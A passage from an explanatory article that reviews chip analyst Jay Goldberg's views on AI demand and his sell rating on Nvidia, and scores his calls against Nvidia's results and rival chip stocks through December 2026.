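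He put AI as an application or platform between the two. This category covered the new products that Google, Meta and Microsoft were competing to build, and he marked it "to be determined". He said ChatGPT had improved since its launch but was no longer new or exciting, and that nobody had found a compelling consumer application. That claim was hard to defend even then, because OpenAI reported 200 million weekly ChatGPT users that same month.

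Goldberg also doubted that buyers would pay extra for AI in their devices. When he asked chip companies why he should spend even $1 more on an "AI PC", he got "an awkward silence". He had told Jiwei that he expected a phone maker that had paid $20 for last year's processor to offer $20 for this year's, with the AI functions included. In November 2025 Bajarin and Goldberg noted that Qualcomm was benefiting from higher prices in Android phones, although AI was only one of several possible reasons.

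His remarks on programming are the most outdated. He cited an internal Google analysis in which about half the company's programmers used AI tools. They produced 20% more code, but extra review time cut the net gain to about 10%. Those tools mostly suggested code for a person to check, whereas by 2026 AI agents could write a program, run it and correct the errors themselves. In May 2026 *The Circuit* discussed how running code written by AI was pushing demand for server processors far above earlier estimates.

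Goldberg's view seems to have changed as well. The podcast's summary for 9 November 2026 describes both hosts as "highly bullish" on business use of AI and cites a shortage of computing capacity at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. According to another summary two weeks later, adoption might take much longer than the market expected. These summaries are weak evidence of his views because they appear to be machine-written and rarely separate his opinions from Bajarin's.

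### Nvidia and China in August 2024

In the NZZ interview, Goldberg called Nvidia "untouchable" in the type of computing that people call AI. He said that AMD and a group of startups were far behind and that Nvidia had "incredible software". But he thought its share price already reflected expectations of exciting applications that did not yet exist.

In Goldberg's pessimistic case, Nvidia's market share would fall from 80% to 50% or 45%, and in his optimistic case it would stay at 80% for five years. He expected something in between. He thought Nvidia would lose business mainly to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centers, as they designed their own chips. Google was the most advanced, and he thought it would probably stop buying from Nvidia eventually. Amazon would find this harder because it rents computers to other companies, and a customer such as a bank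 launching a chatbot would not want to learn Amazon's system.

Nvidia could grow even in the pessimistic case. If the market doubled while its share fell from 80% to 45%, its sales would still rise by an eighth. A case for selling the shares therefore needed not only competition but also weaker spending on AI, lower profit margins, or a share price too high to be justified by either.

The interview's headline came from his view of China, whose build-out of chip factories he called "scary". American export controls had restricted China's access to the most advanced equipment, so its manufacturers were adding a lot of capacity for older types of chip. Cars and industrial machines use many of these, and Goldberg had told Jiwei that both markets were growing quickly. A chip factory costs so much to build that its owner has reason to keep it running even when chip prices are low, so excess capacity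 in China could hurt Western suppliers that depend on older chips.

He returned to the subject in April 2025 on the podcast ChinaTalk, with trade specialist Bill Reinsch. According to ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Jay Goldberg*, they discussed whether broad American tariffs could speed up China's rise in older chips and in analog chips, which handle signals such as sound and temperature. Goldberg described American chip designers' fear of losing sales in China. He also described a loophole that let circuit boards assembled in Mexico avoid the duties.

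## Seaport Research Partners and the sell rating on Nvidia

Goldberg joined Seaport Research Partners in early 2025, according to the financial data site Fintool. No stronger source gives a date, but this one is consistent with his first known ratings there, which he published on 30 April 2025.

The firm opened in 2021 as a division of the brokerage Seaport Global Securities, which has more than 4,000 institutional accounts, according to Integrity Research's *Seaport Research Partners Adds Two High Profile Research Analyst Hires*. In an April 2026 press release, Seaport Research Partners (2026) said it had 29 senior analysts and strategists and described itself as a platform for "entrepreneurial equity analysts" that offers benefits including ownership and "economic alignment". That probably means an analyst's pay depends closely on what clients pay for that analyst's work. If so, a lone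 sell rating also has commercial value, because an institution that already receives dozens of buy recommendations on Nvidia has little reason to pay for another.

Goldberg began by rating Nvidia a sell and its competitor Broadcom a buy. He added coverage of Qualcomm in May 2025, Arm in August, and CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, in September. The list at Stock Analysis also shows that he upgraded Texas Instruments and Analog Devices to neutral in July and Intel to neutral in September, so he must have rated all three a sell before that. Nvidia was therefore one of at least four stocks he rated a sell in his first months. Benzinga reported that he raised Intel to buy in January 2026, with a $65 target.

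### The argument of April 2025

Nvidia's shares closed at about $109 the day before Goldberg's first rating. His $100 target was only 8% lower, while the average target on Wall Street was $164.29, as Ashraf reported in *Nvidia Gets A Rare ‘Sell’ Rating On Wall Street*. Goldberg told clients that AI might do well that year but that Nvidia was "likely to underperform relative to peers", so his forecast was as much about how it would compare with other chip stocks as about its price.

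Goldberg thought investors already knew the good news about Nvidia. The company had sold all the Blackwell chips it could make that year, so he thought it would struggle to beat analysts' forecasts, according to Insider Monkey's *NVDA Receives a Rare Sell Rating From Analyst*. He told Sternlicht that TSMC, the contract manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, had no more capacity to give it. Seeing little that could lift the shares further, he turned to the risks.

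He expected customers to slow their AI spending in 2026 because many were still waiting for a return on what they had already spent. He also thought Nvidia's systems were hard to install because they had cooling and configuration problems that ordinary data centers do not have. Its largest customers were also designing their own chips, as he had pointed out in 2024. Sherwood News' *There’s only one Wall Street analyst with a sell rating on Nvidia* quotes these points from a document Goldberg supplied. In a Bloomberg interview, he compared the boom to the building of telecom networks in the 1990s, according to Longport's *Set a target price of $100! NVIDIA's "only short*. Cisco, which sold equipment for those networks, was still trading below its 2000 peak when he spoke and did not pass it until December 2025.

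Goldberg also worried about government policy. Washington had just required a license for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with export rules for China, and Nvidia expected to write off $5.5 billion of inventory. Goldberg told Sternlicht that American chip policy was "at best, chaotic", and he also criticized the previous administration. By September 2025 he was also citing a shortage of skilled workers and the slow adoption of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), according to Motley Fool's *Why Is This Wall Street Analyst So Bearish on Nvidia?* (2025).

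Goldberg acknowledged one main risk to his argument, that "unforeseen advances" in AI could set off another surge in demand.

### What happened to demand

In April 2026, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, another research firm, argued that AI agents had raised the need for computing so much that every credible chipmaker could sell all it made, as South (2026) reported in *Wall Street Analyst Warns Hyperscaler Custom Chips Pose ‘Significant Risk’*. Nvidia's results support that argument. Quarterly revenue rose 85% from a year earlier to $81.6 billion in the May 2026 results, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Price Expected to Rise, Seaport Research Partners Analyst Says*. In August it was up 106% to $96.2 billion, according to Rich (2026) in *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Keeps Buy Rating at The Goldman Sachs Group*. Goldberg had expected spending to slow that year, but Nvidia's growth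 sped up, so that part of Goldberg's argument was wrong.

The claim that Nvidia would struggle to beat forecasts also proved wrong. In November the company reported revenue of $115.84 billion, $7 billion more than analysts expected and its sixth straight quarter ahead of them, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Q3 2027* (2026). Goldberg had treated the supply of chips as nearly fixed, but Nvidia kept buying more. Its purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $95.2 billion in South's account of April 2026 to $279 billion by November.

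Losing sales in China hurt Nvidia less than Goldberg had feared. The company forecast $130 billion of revenue for the following quarter while assuming it would sell no data center processors there. Despite installation problems, its next generation of systems, Vera Rubin, reached customers faster than any before it, according to management. Those problems may have been costly, though, since Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72%.

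Goldberg's point about custom chips has held up best. In a radio interview in April 2026, he said they had "the potential" to "entirely disrupt Nvidia". By then, Amazon's chip business had passed $20 billion in annualized revenue, and both Amazon and Google were offering their chips to other companies. Huang regularly replied that Nvidia had competed with custom chips for years and kept its lead through CUDA, the software programmers use to run its processors. Rasgon thought asking who was winning was "the wrong question" while supply was short.

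By November, Rasgon saw Nvidia's rivals making real gains. Broadcom, which helps Google and others design their chips, forecast data center revenue of $115 billion in 2027 and $230 billion in 2028, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon Downgrades Nvidia After Jensen Huang's Exit* (2026). Yet Nvidia's data center revenue had just grown 110% in a year. Goldberg was right that customers would find alternatives, but growth in the market outweighed any share Nvidia lost. The competition will matter more to Nvidia's revenue if supply ever catches up with demand.

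### Who pays for the chips

In late 2025 Goldberg's argument shifted from whether customers would want Nvidia's chips to whether they could pay for them. By December the shares were up 62% since his first rating, and he still made shorting Nvidia his top idea for 2026. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less.)

Goldberg had set out much of the case in a note on Sunday, 30 November 2025, which Asianet Newsable summarized. *Seaport Global Maintains Sell on NVIDIA (NVDA), Citing TPU Competition* (Ahmed, 2025) dates the note a day later. It repeated a price target of $140. Motley Fool still gave his target as $100 on 24 September, so he must have raised it between then and the note.

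Goldberg called Nvidia's accounting "opaque", although he said online speculation about it was not evidence of wrongdoing. His main example was $26 billion that Nvidia had committed to cloud computing services. Nvidia said this paid for its own research and for a cloud service it sold. Goldberg thought it worked more like a rebate. In his reading, a cloud company buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promises to rent whatever capacity the company cannot fill. The promise makes the purchase safer for the cloud company and its lenders, but Nvidia records the sale now and bears the cost later if demand falls short.

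He also counted $6 billion that Nvidia had invested in private companies that year, another $17 billion it had promised, and a possible $100 billion for OpenAI under a deal not yet signed. Nvidia also faced competition from Google's custom chips, called TPUs. He thought they already beat Nvidia's systems on some tasks, and Google's effort to win over outside developers surprised him.

Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley took nearly the opposite view, raising his price target to $250 and reporting that customers' "biggest anxiety" was getting enough Nvidia products. Both analysts could be right, because a company can badly need chips and still depend on Nvidia's help to pay for them.

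Nvidia greatly increased its support for its customers over the following year. *Only One Analyst Rates Nvidia a Sell* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that its guarantees came to $108.5 billion by November 2026, and that management expected AI laboratories backed by Nvidia's balance sheet to supply about a quarter of the next year's business. Customers were taking 60 days to pay on average, up from 45. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, acknowledged that some people would call the arrangement "circular financing".

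Bulls pointed to the share price, which had fallen to about 12 times expected annual earnings. That is cheap for a company whose sales are doubling, and Goldman Sachs kept a $300 price target. But expected earnings depend partly on sales to the customers whose finances are in doubt, so the low multiple doesn't prove the bulls right.

AI stocks fell on 4 December 2026 because of media reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue had been flat for two months at $50 billion, almost 20% below its internal forecast, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026), an article in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. Nvidia's shares lost nearly 8%. The company also confirmed that its quarterly filing would be late because of a material weakness in its internal controls. The weakness it described was that senior managers had not reported relationships as company policy required. This had nothing to do with cloud commitments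 and does not prove "opaque accounting".

### Broadcom and AMD

In 2025, Goldberg preferred Broadcom to Nvidia. He described the AI chip market to Sternlicht as "very much a contest between Nvidia and Broadcom" and thought investors had not fully understood Broadcom's side of it. He started with a $230 price target when Broadcom's shares were around $192, and had raised it to $430 by early 2026, according to AllMind's *Nvidia Stock vs. Broadcom Stock*.

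In April 2026 Goldberg cut Broadcom, his favorite stock, to neutral, with the shares at $344.51. Webull's *This Broadcom Analyst Is No Longer Bullish Despite Google Agreement* gives his reasons. Broadcom, AMD and Nvidia had all been drawn into helping AI data centers raise money, and he doubted that every announced project could be built on time. He was making the same objection to Nvidia, whose problems he considered worse than Broadcom's. Broadcom's revenue was still on course to grow 60% that year. The downgrade was well timed, since Broadcom had gained about 79% while he recommended it and was slightly below the downgrade price on 1 December 2026.

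He handled AMD less well. He cut it from buy to neutral on 4 September 2025, a month before an agreement to supply OpenAI sent the shares up by almost a quarter in one day. He had returned it to buy by 6 May 2026, judging by 13Foresight's list. On 31 May, The Wall Street Transcript published an interview with him titled *Nvidia Capacity Limits Create Opening for AMD and Broadcom*. A year earlier he had argued that the same limits meant Nvidia could not surprise investors. He now saw them as a reason to expect buyers to turn to its competitors, a view close to Rasgon's. This fits poorly with his complaint in April that AMD was among the companies propping up their customers, and 13Foresight still listed him as neutral on Broadcom in June.

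### Huang, Washington and China

In November 2026 Nvidia's board was investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. US intelligence reportedly believed that she was a Chinese asset, which Huang disputes. Goldberg told clients that it "would be a mistake for everyone involved" if Huang lost his job over the matter, according to MarketWatch's *Even Wall Street's lone Nvidia bear says forcing out CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Of the 73 analysts MarketWatch counted covering Nvidia, only Goldberg had a sell rating. FN2 listed three bearish ratings that month, probably because it counted differently.

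Goldberg saw "an organized political campaign" behind the affair. He pointed to the timing of the allegations and to a year of press reports that people in Washington resented Huang's closeness to President Trump. Huang had used that closeness to defend Nvidia's business in China. Trump banned sales of its reduced-power chips there in spring 2025, then reversed the ban and later agreed to let Nvidia sell the more advanced H200 in return for a cut for the government. Goldberg thought the lobbying that won these concessions had begun to backfire. He admitted that he did not know how accurate the reports of resentment were, so his evidence for an organized campaign is thin.

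His business case for keeping Huang was stronger. He saw no ready replacement, partly because Huang had dozens of direct reports and took part in every major decision. Goldberg also credited Huang with "bold moves". MarketWatch cited the example of Nvidia's large investments in companies that buy its chips, such as CoreWeave. Goldberg had spent the previous year warning clients about that kind of spending, but he could admire the strategy and still think the shares were too risky.

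Huang resigned days later. *Cramer Calls NVIDIA Cheap After Revenue More Than Doubled* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) says the board ruled out his return on 17 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

### The score

The original call failed on absolute return. South put Nvidia's gain at 92% over the year to the end of April 2026, almost exactly the life of the rating. The shares then rose as high as $243.37. They closed at $150.57 on 3 December 2026, according to the Chinese market report *道指终结七连阳，AMD涨7.14%* (楚楚, 2026), and fell to about $139 the next day. Even at that price, a client who sold at $109 had missed a gain of 27%.

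The short sale he recommended in December 2025 did better. Nvidia's shares fell 21% from $175.02 in the middle of that month to their price on 4 December 2026. But at the year's high a short seller had a paper loss of 39%, and many would have closed their positions. The profit also owed much to luck, because the shares lost 22% in the month to 9 November, as the Huang affair broke, and Goldberg's argument had not anticipated a scandal.

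Goldberg's price targets for Nvidia missed by less each time. The shares never fell to his first target of $100 and traded at roughly twice that after a year. They fell below his $140 target on 4 December 2026, a year and four days after the note that repeated it. He had already raised his target to $180 on 21 May 2026, when the shares were at $221.66. They were below $180 by 9 November and 23% below it on 4 December. The average analyst target in May was $298.69, so his was much closer, though all the May targets still had months to run. If he hasn't lowered his target since, he is rating the shares a sell while expecting them to rise by about 30%.

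Goldberg's sell rating looks better when Nvidia is compared with other chip stocks. The table uses closing prices without dividends, and the April 2025 figures for Broadcom, AMD and the index are rounded. The latest prices for Broadcom and AMD come from 21世纪经济报道's *美股AI芯片板块普遍上涨，超威半导体涨8.40%* (2026). The latest figure for the PHLX Semiconductor index, a standard measure of chip stocks, comes from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

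| | 29 April 2025 | December 2025 | December 2026 | Change to December 2025 | Change to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $109 | $175.02 (mid-month) | $150.57 (3 Dec) | +61% | +38% |
| Broadcom | $192 | $359.93 (mid-month) | $341.86 (1 Dec) | +87% | +78% |
| AMD | $96 | $210.78 (mid-month) | $463.70 (1 Dec) | +120% | +380% |
| PHLX index | 4,200 | 7,083.13 (31 Dec) | 9,626.80 (2 Dec) | +69% | +129% |

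Goldberg forecast that Nvidia would lag its peers in 2025, and it lagged both Broadcom and AMD. A client who followed his advice and moved from Nvidia into Broadcom had gained roughly twice as much by December 2026 as one who kept Nvidia. Few clients will have earned AMD's full return on his advice, since he was neutral on the stock for up to eight months. Nvidia was only slightly behind the index at the end of 2025. Most of the gap opened in 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell and the index rose by more than a third.
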